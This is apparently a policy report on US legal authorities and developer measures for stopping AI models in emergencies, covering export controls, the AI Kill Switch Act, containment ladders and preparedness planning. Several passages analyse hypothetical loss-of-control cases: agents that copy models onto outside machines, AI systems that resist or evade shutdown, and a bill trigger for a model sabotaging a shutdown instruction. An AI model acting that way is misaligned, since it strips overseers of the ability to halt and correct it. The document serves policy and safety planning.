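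Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the letter to Anthropic. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a rule against exports that could end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

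Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both a poor fit. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. More fundamentally, people who use a model over the internet send questions and get answers but never receive the model. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules.

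Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce the model's abilities, foreign access starts to look like an export. But the rules on deemed exports weaken this argument, because they exempt compiled programs even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from them.

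Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, is more sympathetic. He calls the government's authority plausible, because a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build cyber weapons. But a ban on all foreign use would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently doubted that existing law already covered it.

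No court had ruled on these questions before the order ended. Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026), and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A 2024 Supreme Court ruling would help any future challenger, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. But Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging agencies in court, which would make a challenge harder.

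*The Department of Commerce Restricted Access to Anthropic's Latest Models*, by Koren, Kurland and Mehta at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, analyses how the order came about and how the dispute might be resolved. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a CSIS column by the former export control chief William Reinsch, looks at the longer term. He expects strict controls on AI to encourage foreign buyers to look elsewhere, as controls on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment did. An 18-day shutdown without public reasons might have that effect, though a one-day suspension in an emergency hardly would.

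### Four other powers

The table compares export controls with the other laws that officials might try. Nearly all of them work within a day, but none clearly covers a model that is endangering people inside the United States.

| Power | Who invokes it | What it covers | Speed | Main limit from the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Sending goods, software or technology abroad, or releasing technology to foreigners | Immediate, by letter | Since 2024, no deference to an agency's reading of an unclear law |
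| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President, after declaring a national emergency | Dealings in which foreigners have an interest, when the threat comes largely from abroad | Same day | Supreme Court, February 2026: the Act doesn't authorise tariffs |
| Defense Production Act | President, usually through a department | Making companies put defence orders first, and allocating supplies | Hours to days | The 1952 steel ruling still bars seizures without legal authority |
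| Section 706, Communications Act | President, by proclamation | Radio stations in a national emergency; wire networks in war or under threat of war | Same day | Courts have hardly tested it |
| State emergency laws | Governor | Disasters within the state, often including "man-made" ones | Same day | Michigan's Supreme Court struck down open-ended emergencies in 2020 |

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act mainly for sanctions. If a foreign government were behind the outbreak case, President Trump could freeze its agents' assets and ban Americans from doing business with them. That wouldn't stop an American accomplice from using the chatbot. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may qualify. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* reports that the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the Act doesn't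 let a president impose tariffs. The justices in the majority might be equally reluctant to rule that it lets a president switch off software.

The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies do things than to making them stop. Congress defined national defence to include emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure, so in the agent case the president could require a cloud company to put the search for the agents ahead of its other customers' work. An aggressive reading of the power to allocate supplies might also let the president move computing capacity away from a dangerous model. Nobody appears to have tried this, so it would be risky to rely on that reading for the first time in an emergency.

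In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use this Act against Anthropic to expand the Pentagon's use of Claude, not to restrict it. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply chain risk. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California found these measures illegal. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no fair chance to respond, and broken the law on supply chain risks.

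The ruling suggests what a lawful emergency order would need, although it doesn't concern export controls and binds no other court. Officials would have to point to a danger they can explain, not just say they distrust a company. They could probably act before hearing the company's side, but only if the matter were urgent, since the judge objected partly because the government had shown no urgency.

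Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes described as an internet kill switch. It lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, but wire networks only in war or under threat of war. Lawyers have long argued over whether it covers the internet, and it is even less clear that it covers a data centre full of AI chips. Using it could also do serious damage in the agent case, because cutting a developer's network connection might cut off the engineers trying to reach the agents.

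The remaining option is an order from a state governor. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many state emergency laws define a disaster broadly enough to include one caused by AI, and let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. A governor's order applies only within the state, but California's would cover the headquarters of several leading developers. Orders from different governors could also conflict, with one state requiring a developer to shut a model down and another requiring it to keep the model running for hospitals.

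### The case for a dedicated law

Supporters of a new law could put their argument in four steps:

1. In some emergencies, stopping or restricting a model would save lives, and its developer will refuse or wait too long.
2. No existing law lets the government order this quickly and on grounds that would hold up in court.
3. Officials who want such an order will stretch an unsuitable law to get it, with little explanation and no clear end date.
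4. Congress can write a law that is fast enough for an emergency and still restrains the people who use it.

If all this is right, Congress should write the law before an emergency, when legislators can still argue about its limits.

A developer might refuse an order to stop, but refusal would be a problem in fewer cases than it seems. In the agent case, the developer wants to stop its agents as much as anyone does. In the radiological case, a suspension wouldn't help. A dispute is most likely in the outbreak case, where the developer's interests and the public's differ most. Anthropic's conduct in June shows that a company can turn down requests from very senior officials, but not that the refusal put anyone in danger.

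Kessler considers existing law adequate. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't cooperate, and that more regulation doesn't mean more national security. The June order is the best evidence for his view. Commerce sent one letter and two models were offline within hours, without a new law or any need to publish secrets. Developers that saw this may also agree more quickly next time.

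But the letter had that effect only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that checks passports, or sells only to companies it has verified, could respond to the same letter by cutting off its foreign customers and continuing to serve Americans. In the outbreak case, the suspect's accomplice could easily be an American in Ohio, and the order would then cut off foreign customers but not the person it was meant to stop. The developer could also ask a judge to block the order, and the government would have to explain why a domestic epidemic was an export problem.

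R Street Institute objects more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The objection is strong for model parameters that someone has copied or stolen, but weaker for a hosted model, because the developer's servers are the chokepoint, as Anthropic's compliance showed.

June's events give the third step the most support. On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later testified that his bureau had not sought an interagency review and did not need one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest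 U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepted that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but told MeriTalk that the decision needed protection from "impulse and political favoritism".

### Cato's warning about abuse

The main argument against a new law is that officials would use it too readily. The Cato Institute worries that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency happens. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. Much of the public would therefore be receptive to a politician who invoked emergency powers against an AI company.

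Cato takes its examples from COVID-19. A 1945 Michigan law let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's Supreme Court struck it down during the pandemic. Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution in 2021 so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. In both states the limits came after governors had used the powers, and Cato thinks this timing made the debate needlessly partisan.

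Federal law has the same weakness. A national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, but the expiry date does little to limit the power because the president can renew it alone. Presidents renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

Cato doesn't oppose emergency powers altogether, but it asks that any emergency declaration be based on objective, verifiable findings, ideally from a technical body independent of the company involved. Legislators would have to approve a declaration within a short period, such as 14 days, or it would lapse. Each declaration would also have a fixed duration, and every renewal would require new evidence and a new vote. The law would list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

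Cato wrote these proposals for governors, but they suit a federal law equally well, and the events of June are a rough test of them. The first alarm came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. Even a sincere report from a company in that position shouldn't be enough to shut down a competitor's product. Under a 14-day limit, Lutnick would at least have had to explain himself to Congress, which would have had to vote by 26 June, the day he partly relented.

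Independent findings are harder to get in the first hours. In the agent case, the developer's own warning might be the only evidence, and Cato would not let a company's internal warning trigger emergency powers by itself. This restriction is less of a problem because a developer that raises the alarm will usually stop its model without an order. The government needs the power to compel a developer when the developer objects, and independent findings are worth having in those cases.

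### What the law would have to contain

Aviation law shows that an emergency order can be fast and reviewable. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately if safety requires it. The airline then has 48 hours to contest whether there is an emergency, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, must rule within five days, while the suspension remains in effect.

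A law for AI models could follow the same order:

| Stage | What would happen |
|---|---|
| First hour | A Senate-confirmed official orders the narrowest measure that would work, on reasonable grounds that the model is contributing to mass casualties or soon will |
| 24 hours | CAISI or another technical body gives a written finding, or the order lapses |
| 5 days | A judge who can see secret evidence decides whether the emergency is real |
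| 14 days | The order ends unless Congress extends it |

These periods are illustrative. The trigger would have to depend on what the measure would achieve as well as how serious the danger is. On the public evidence, the June order would probably have failed at the 24-hour stage, because no one has shown that an attacker was using the bypass, and other models could do the same thing.

In the outbreak case, health officials whose request had been refused could get a one-day block on the chatbot's detailed biology answers within the hour. If CAISI's biologists found the next morning that the answers were no better than a textbook, the block would lapse. If they found the answers useful, the developer's lawyers would have a finding to challenge, whereas Anthropic had none on the evening of 12 June.

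None of this would stop an official determined to ignore the law. The statute on supply chain risks already had definitions and procedures when Hegseth used it against Anthropic, and the government conceded that he made procedural errors. The judge ruled six months after the measures began. That is far too long for a company whose main product is switched off, so quick review matters more than carefully worded limits.

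A bill in Congress covers part of this. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Yona (2026), in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, reports that it would amend the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the department could order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. CyberScoop reports that CISA could require developers to install the means to do so, but doubts that kill switches would solve the problem.

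*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on the sponsor's website, cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the power to order a shutdown. But that power wouldn't have helped that week, because nobody yet knew that the agents were OpenAI's. Giving the power to CISA would also suit an attack by AI agents much better than an outbreak. And a power that begins only after a catastrophe couldn't be used to prevent an imminent one. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

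Any such law should also specify that it is the only way to suspend a model in a domestic emergency. Otherwise, an official who couldn't get the technical finding, or who lost in front of the judge, could immediately send the company another export letter.

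## What a developer can do to contain harm

A containment measure limits continuing harm from a model. It doesn't treat people already hurt, and it usually doesn't fix what went wrong. The developer's engineers have to carry it out, whether the developer is obeying an order, granting a request or acting on its own decision. They have many options besides leaving the model on or turning it off, and they can often start the mildest measures before anyone has decided on the severe ones.

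### A ladder of measures

The table orders six measures by severity. The times and the people in the last column are rough suggestions for a well-prepared developer.

| Measure | Likely speed | What it stops | What it breaks | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Minutes | The loss of evidence | Almost nothing, though the company keeps private data for longer | Duty officer |
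| Close accounts | Minutes, once someone has identified them | Those users, until they open new accounts | Service for anyone wrongly suspected; may alert an accomplice | Duty officer, after asking the police |
| Restrict a function | Under an hour to switch off web access; days to build a new filter | One kind of use, for everybody | Legitimate work of the same kind | Head of security |
| Return to an earlier model | An hour to a day | Anything only the newer model can do | Products built around the newer model | Heads of security and product |
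| Suspend the model | Minutes to hours | All use of the copies the developer controls | Every service that depends on the model | Chief executive, or the night security team if nobody senior answers |
| Stop computing clusters | Minutes to cut the power; hours for an orderly stop | Everything running there, even agents nobody has counted | Other models and other customers on the same machines | Developer and the data centre's owner |

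Preserving records belongs at the bottom of the ladder, even though it is not a containment measure, because it is nearly harmless and because the measures above it can destroy evidence. Cutting the power to a machine, for example, erases whatever was stored only in its memory.

A developer also has two intermediate options. It can cap each user's hourly requests, which slows a swarm of agents but does little to stop a poisoner who needs only one good answer. It can also suspend the model for everyone except approved customers, such as hospitals.

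Reverting to an earlier model helps only if that model is less dangerous. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's older models could reproduce the exploit that worried officials, so reverting to one of them would not have prevented it.

### The deployment-correction framework

Most of these measures come from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. (O'Brien later led the proposal for disclosing dangerous capabilities early.) The researchers began from the observation that testing before release won't find every danger, partly because users keep discovering new ways to get more out of a model. They adapted a standard guide to computer security incidents and described the work in four stages:

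1. **Prepare.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, decides who may order each measure, and agrees backup arrangements with customers whose work is critical to safety. Its contracts should let it interrupt the service.
2. **Monitor.** Staff watch how people use the model, separate real incidents from false alarms, and pass serious ones up the company.
3. **Execute.** The developer alerts the government and other companies, judges how severe the incident is, limits the damage, and then fixes the cause. Critical customers move to their backups.
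4. **Recover.** Engineers test the repair, ideally with outsiders, before anyone restores the service. The company tells its customers what happened and investigates why it missed the danger.

The execution stage separates containment from remediation (fixing the underlying fault). A developer can close a dangerous user's account in minutes, but retraining the model so that it no longer helps such users may take weeks. Officials who ask on the first evening whether the problem is fixed may be told yes when it has only been contained.

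The leader of a developer's security team may have to decide alone whether to shut down a model, as in one of the researchers' hypothetical cases. At one in the morning, a model starts giving many users answers unrelated to their questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except essential customers, but the strange answers continue. By five o'clock, the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. Engineers later discover that the model itself caused the incident.

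That leader needed the authority in advance. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota, where any production-line worker can pull a cord to call for a pause. They also want an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. A fairly junior person can safely have the power to suspend a model, because the company can reverse a wrongful suspension the next morning. Restoring a dangerous model may do irreversible harm, so senior staff should make that decision once they are rested.

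Automatic limits act faster than any duty officer can, which matters when a failure does damage quickly. In 2012 a faulty trading program cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. But the people who set an automatic limit have to foresee the problem, and a limit that is too sensitive will keep interrupting customers needlessly. Automation is therefore best suited to mild measures and to failures that unfold quickly.

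### When the software won't stop

The framework assumes that the developer still controls access to its model, which may no longer be true in the agent case. Two later works deal with loss of control. The first, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that companies' safety policies differed on how to escalate a risk. The report describes ordinary security tools, such as firewalls and malware detection, as essential but says they may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. It therefore asks developers to prepare rapid, flexible measures.

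*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds a way of choosing among the measures. It covers only extreme cases, in which regaining control is very costly or impossible, and builds partly on a classification in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). It divides the very costly cases into accidental ones, where systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and adversarial ones, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it.

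Accidents call for circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. These breakers trip automatically, separate the systems involved, and are easy to reset. Against an adversary, the recommended response is escalation, in which officials authorise each stronger step deliberately and keep it in force until they have verified that the danger is over.

He also sorts the measures into three classes by what they disrupt:

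- Class 0 affects at most a single data centre, and a developer can usually manage it alone.
- Class 1 closes computing clusters or whole cloud regions, or cuts parts of the network.
- Class 2 shuts down power and other critical infrastructure, probably interrupting food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. None of the three hypothetical cases comes anywhere near justifying it.

The agent case starts in Class 0 and may need Class 1 once agents are running on other people's computers. But nobody would know on the first night whether the agents were malfunctioning or resisting, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how responders would tell the difference. Until they can, it seems safer to trip the circuit-breakers immediately and leave them tripped until someone has checked for an adversary.

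He suggests moving up a class when the damage the incident has done roughly equals the damage the stronger measures would do. This rule would stop officials from closing a cloud region over a nuisance, but it counts harm that nobody can now prevent, and the decision should depend on harm still to come. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agents have done $100 million of damage, that the total doubles every six hours, and that closing the cloud regions they run in would stop them at a cost of $1 billion. If officials wait for the damage to reach $1 billion, they will wait about 20 hours, and the incident will cost $2 billion altogether. If they act at once, it will cost $1.1 billion. Waiting makes sense only if the developer has a good chance of stopping the agents by itself in the meantime.

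His distinction between containment and what he calls threat neutralisation is more useful. A contained system may only be dormant or cut off, and if officials lift the restrictions before dealing with it, they face the same threat again. In the agent case, a first hour without activity is therefore not enough reason to reconnect the hospitals.

### The measures in the three cases

In the outbreak case, suspension may come too late, because the suspect received the chatbot's answers over several months and patients are already in hospital. O'Brien and colleagues discuss an almost identical example, in which staff catch a user designing a pathogen. Closing the account may be enough at that stage, but once the user has widely circulated the design, the incident can no longer be contained. After that, stronger restrictions can only prevent a repeat.

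The records matter most because they may help doctors identify the pathogen and can show whether other users received the same answers. Preserving them should take minutes, and the developer can then block detailed biology answers for a day while the FBI looks for an accomplice.

The 2023 paper suggests a more drastic response to a case like this, in which only critical users keep the current model and everyone else gets the previous generation. Its example of a trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. In the outbreak case, that evidence might take weeks to establish, so the narrower block is a better first step. It can also exempt hospital laboratories, which will be unusually busy.

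The radiological case needs only the first rung, preserving the dead suspect's conversations.

In the agent case, the developer should prioritize stopping the source over collecting evidence. Engineers should end the test, suspend the model and cancel the passwords and digital keys the agents have been using. If anyone doubts that this has worked, the engineers should stop the cluster. They should copy the logs at the same time if it causes no delay, and otherwise accept losing them.

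Neilon (2024), in *From Crisis to Control*, calls shutdown a last resort, which is good advice for a model with millions of users. But a model under test may have no customers, and then suspending it harms hardly anyone. The severity of a measure depends on who is using the model, so a measure normally held in reserve can sometimes be among the least disruptive.

Suspension will also stop agents on outside computers if they are small programs that rely on a model on the developer's servers for every decision, as many agents are. If the agents have copied the model onto other machines, they will keep running. The developer should tell CISA within the first hour which case it believes is true, because in the second case the hospitals must stay disconnected while someone finds the machines. A frontier model needs far more computing power than a hospital's desktop computers have, so the search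 would probably start with companies that rent out specialised chips.

### Hard tests for a kill switch

A kill switch, a mechanism for stopping an AI system immediately, can let an operator choose how much to shut down. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

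All such switches have the limitation Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point described in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*: "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

Containment fails most clearly with open-weight models, because the developer can't recall copies people have downloaded. Cloud companies can still stop some of those copies, because most large-scale AI services run on their clusters. O'Brien and colleagues propose a telephone line between law enforcement and these companies, so that the companies could identify a customer running a harmful model and shut it down. Investigators would first have to trace the harm to the right company, and the proposal wouldn't cover a small model running on a home computer.

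A developer's ability to stop a copy of its model abroad depends on who controls that copy. If the developer rents a data centre in another country, its engineers can probably stop the model there with the same command they use at home. If thieves have taken the parameters abroad, the developer cannot shut that copy down. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security proposed chips that would not run without a valid licence. These could stop even a stolen copy, but only if it ran on the new chips, and replacing the chips already in use would take years. Whoever issued the licences would also hold power over every lawful user of the chips.

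Developers often sell a model through several cloud providers, some of which may run copies on their own machines, and this makes the model harder to suspend everywhere. Suppose five providers host a model and each independently has a 90% chance of stopping it within an hour of a request. The chance that all five do so is only about 59%. Stopping four of the five may be enough for a misused chatbot, because most users lose access, but agents that can move between providers may keep running if even one provider is slow. The developer's contracts should therefore require every host to carry out a suspension immediately, without first reviewing whether it is justified.

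Containment is hardest when hospitals or ambulance dispatchers depend on the model, because suspending it could kill people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting such customers keep access through an approved list, or moving them to an earlier model, other software or human operators. But in another of their hypothetical cases, the company rejects an approved list because attackers might break into the approved accounts. It cuts everyone off instead, and helps critical customers switch to their backups first.

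The decision to shut down a model is much easier if a hospital that uses it can work without it for a day. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about power and food supplies, arguing that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know people will get through it. Another developer's model is a sensible backup if it can handle the extra load when thousands of other customers switch to it at once.

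### Should the law require a switch?

Developers have commercial reasons not to shut down a model even when they can. An outage breaks their customers' products and may send those customers to a competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use, especially if less cautious rivals kept theirs running. A legal duty on all large developers would at least ensure that each could shut its model down when it had to.

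Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed attempt to set out how a developer would contain harm. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to be able to stop new requests, block accounts, cut a model's computing power, disable single capabilities and shut the model down. Any government order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The developer would carry out the order itself, preserve the model's parameters and its records, and accept inspections afterwards.

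Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for violating an emergency order. The higher fine is about fifteen times the daily revenue the smallest covered company would earn from its model, so it is much more serious than the state fines for failing to report.

Some of the bill's triggers, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, don't require any casualties, so an order could come before a catastrophe. But the triggers that Anadolu lists all concern AI systems that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. The chatbot in the outbreak case only answered questions, so the bill might not apply to it however many people fell ill.

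The AI Kill Switch bill might also fail to cover agent incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted it. The bill covers a company only if it offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. An internal research model like the one behind the intrusion has no outside users and earns nothing. Congressman Ted Lieu has said the bill is urgent because closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves, are already hacking companies without authorisation (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

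Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough during a cyber intrusion. He told Reason that officials are more likely to misuse it, and that companies might do only what the law requires instead of competing on safety. His doubt about speed is persuasive when applied to a government shutdown order, as the Hugging Face attack showed. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to build the switch, because a developer could use it without an order as soon as it noticed a problem. A false sense of safety is a real danger, but inspectors could reduce it by asking a company to demonstrate a shutdown.

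An article in CyberScoop warns that a mandatory switch would give attackers a weakness to exploit. Its example is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access. Within a year, researchers had found a flaw that let others misuse that access. The article acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The bill would not give the government access to a developer's servers, and Anthropic took two models offline in an evening even though no law required it to have a switch.

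Even so, someone who seized the controls could cut off every hospital that relied on the model. This complicates another of Gruetzemacher's recommendations, that a circuit-breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. That is the right default for a test environment full of agents, but if the model dispatches ambulances, an attacker could cause an outage just by disabling the breaker. In that case, a failed breaker should raise an alarm and leave the service running.

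Other critics worry about vagueness. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro that a switch without clear standards could itself cause economic harm. Another expert told ITPro that small companies are the most exposed because they are more likely to rely on a single model. Congress hasn't settled on one approach. In September 2026 the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate AI Emergency Button Act, and a House member introduced a bill of the same name eight days later.

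Congress could require developers to be able to stop their models without giving the government the power to order a stop, and the requirement is easier to defend than the power. Such a law should cover internal test models from the day they can run as agents, whether or not they earn money. It should also require a developer to show how long it takes to stop every copy under its control, including those that cloud companies run on its behalf.

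## Staff, plans and exercises prepared in advance

A developer doesn't know how long it needs to stop every copy of its model until somebody has timed it, and the same is true of nearly everything a government would do in an AI emergency. Preparedness means that the people responsible for a task have the authority and tools to do it, and have shown that they can finish it in the time a crisis allows. A plan only assigns the task, such as having CAISI's biologists judge the chatbot's answers in the outbreak case. The government is prepared for that task once two biologists with security clearances have received sample conversations without warning on a Saturday night and produced a usable opinion by Sunday morning.

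Officials still need the plan, because without one they have nothing to test. But simple faults in an untested plan, such as a contact who has changed jobs, can go unnoticed for years.

### What the 2024 preparedness study found

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues used three scenarios to examine how the federal government would detect and respond to dangers from AI. In the first, a company uses a new model to speed up its own AI research about tenfold, overrules its safety team and loses control of the model. In the second, a company pauses work on an equally powerful model until it has better safeguards, but a foreign state steals the parameters, probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes a model's parameters against the advice of some of its scientists. Within months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and people start using the model to help them make biological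 weapons.

The researchers found gaps at three stages, starting with detection. Employees would often see the danger first, but the government might not hear from them. Even under President Biden's order, then in force, a company didn't have to report a dangerous ability it noticed outside a formal safety test.

The next gap was in escalation, or getting a warning to someone senior enough to act on it. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might dismiss the warning because they don't understand why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security. The last gap was in the response, because officials had only recently begun to think about many of these dangers.

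The researchers claim only that their scenarios are plausible, and the scenarios rest on disputed assumptions, such as that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development. A bigger limitation is that the study mostly covers the period before anyone is hurt, so it is less useful to officials who already have patients in hospital. For the stolen and published models, the researchers recommend prevention, because nobody can recall the parameters once they are out. For the runaway model, they suggest that within 48 hours the government should halt development, secure the parameters and call together AI and security experts.

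It made ten recommendations, nine of them about arrangements inside the United States. The table compares these with what is publicly known in December 2026.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with developers' staff | No public programme, though CAISI's testers know many of the engineers |
| A hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency | None announced; a committee of the Super Intelligence Force is designing early warnings |
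| Auditors or resident inspectors inside companies | Outside auditors, under a voluntary accord |
| An AI emergency unit | None; the Force is temporary and works mostly on policy |
| More expertise and awareness of threats | More attention from senior officials, but fewer specialists in some agencies |
| Plans and triggers for specific AI scenarios | None public; the older hazard plans cover part of the work |
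| Regular drills | Occasional tabletop exercises |
| Stronger protection for model parameters | Mostly left to developers |
| Clear responsibilities for each agency | Fairly clear for outbreaks and radiation, unclear for runaway agents |

Most of the progress has been in detection. Federal staff can now get early access to powerful models under President Trump's voluntary framework, and California requires some incident reports. Escalation has improved less, although it should be the easiest to improve. Wasil and colleagues suggest short plans with flowcharts and contact details for officials, developers and the companies that supply computing power. They point to the Transportation Department's emergency response guidebook, in which a firefighter at a crashed tanker can look up the number on its placard and find what to do in the first minutes. A similar page on escaped AI agents could list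 the signs a duty officer should ask about, whom to call and what hospitals should disconnect.

### Planning for many emergencies at once

Officials can't plan for every possible AI emergency, so they have to prioritize. Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top, and experts have started to rank AI risks in the same way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a study in which 272 researchers ranked 24 AI risks and estimated a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030.

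Mengesha and colleagues think this is a poor way to plan for AI. Expert forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, and even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as anyone imagined it. Their main example is from Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread, and the preparations for influenza hadn't allowed for that. Britain's national risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, which leaves out many of the dangers AI might create.

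Their alternative, capability-based planning, starts from what a government would need to be able to do across many different emergencies. Defence planners have used the approach for decades. The AI version has four steps:

1. **Build a library of scenarios.** The researchers took four classes of crisis and chose three two-way distinctions for each. In biology, for example, these were whether anyone intended the harm, whether the user had authority to use the capability, and whether few or many people had access to it. They looked for a scenario for every combination, to spread the scenarios widely. (Twelve of the 15 scenarios in an earlier American planning set were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting preparations.)
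2. **List the capabilities.** Each one pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The full list has 65.
3. **Rate every capability against every scenario.** Raters first judge whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.
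4. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government might count only measures that harm nobody else. Another might count only those that could change the course of the crisis.

Cutting the agents off from rented computers, one capability in the agent case, shows how this would work. The need is obvious. The government probably couldn't improvise it that night, because officials would first have to find out which cloud companies to call and what they could lawfully ask for. If the agents had copied the model onto those machines, nothing else would stop them. The measure would help a great deal, but other customers might lose service. It would therefore qualify under a rule that favours capabilities with no substitute, but not under one that excludes any harm to third parties.

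The team had time to rate only 13 capabilities against a library of 28 scenarios. Twelve of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the government would need the capability and couldn't improvise it. The share was 57% for crises in which someone uses AI to concentrate power, 38% for biological scenarios and 36% for cyber-attacks.

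Getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. Their value fell sharply only when the team judged measures by whether they could change the outcome. Coordination helps in nearly every crisis, but getting institutions to work together could change the outcome in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model in use.

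Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government has a 90% chance of performing each of the 12 when needed, and the chances are independent, it has only a 28% chance of performing them all. Perfecting one capability would raise that to 31%, and lacking one entirely would reduce it to zero. Spending the whole budget on one excellent team would be a mistake if nobody else can do the other jobs.

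These numbers are only illustrative, because at most two people rated each capability, and they were guessing about things that no government has tried. None of the four classes covers a radiological attack. The method shows what a government should be able to do, but not whether any particular government can.

A government with a limited budget also has to consider how likely each scenario is. If it gives every scenario equal weight, it treats an AI takeover as no less probable than an attack on a hospital, and adding more scenarios of one kind makes that kind count for more. Mengesha and colleagues accept this, and their method allows for weights. A sensible compromise would be to use the whole library of scenarios to find what is missing, and rough likelihoods to decide which expensive items to buy first.

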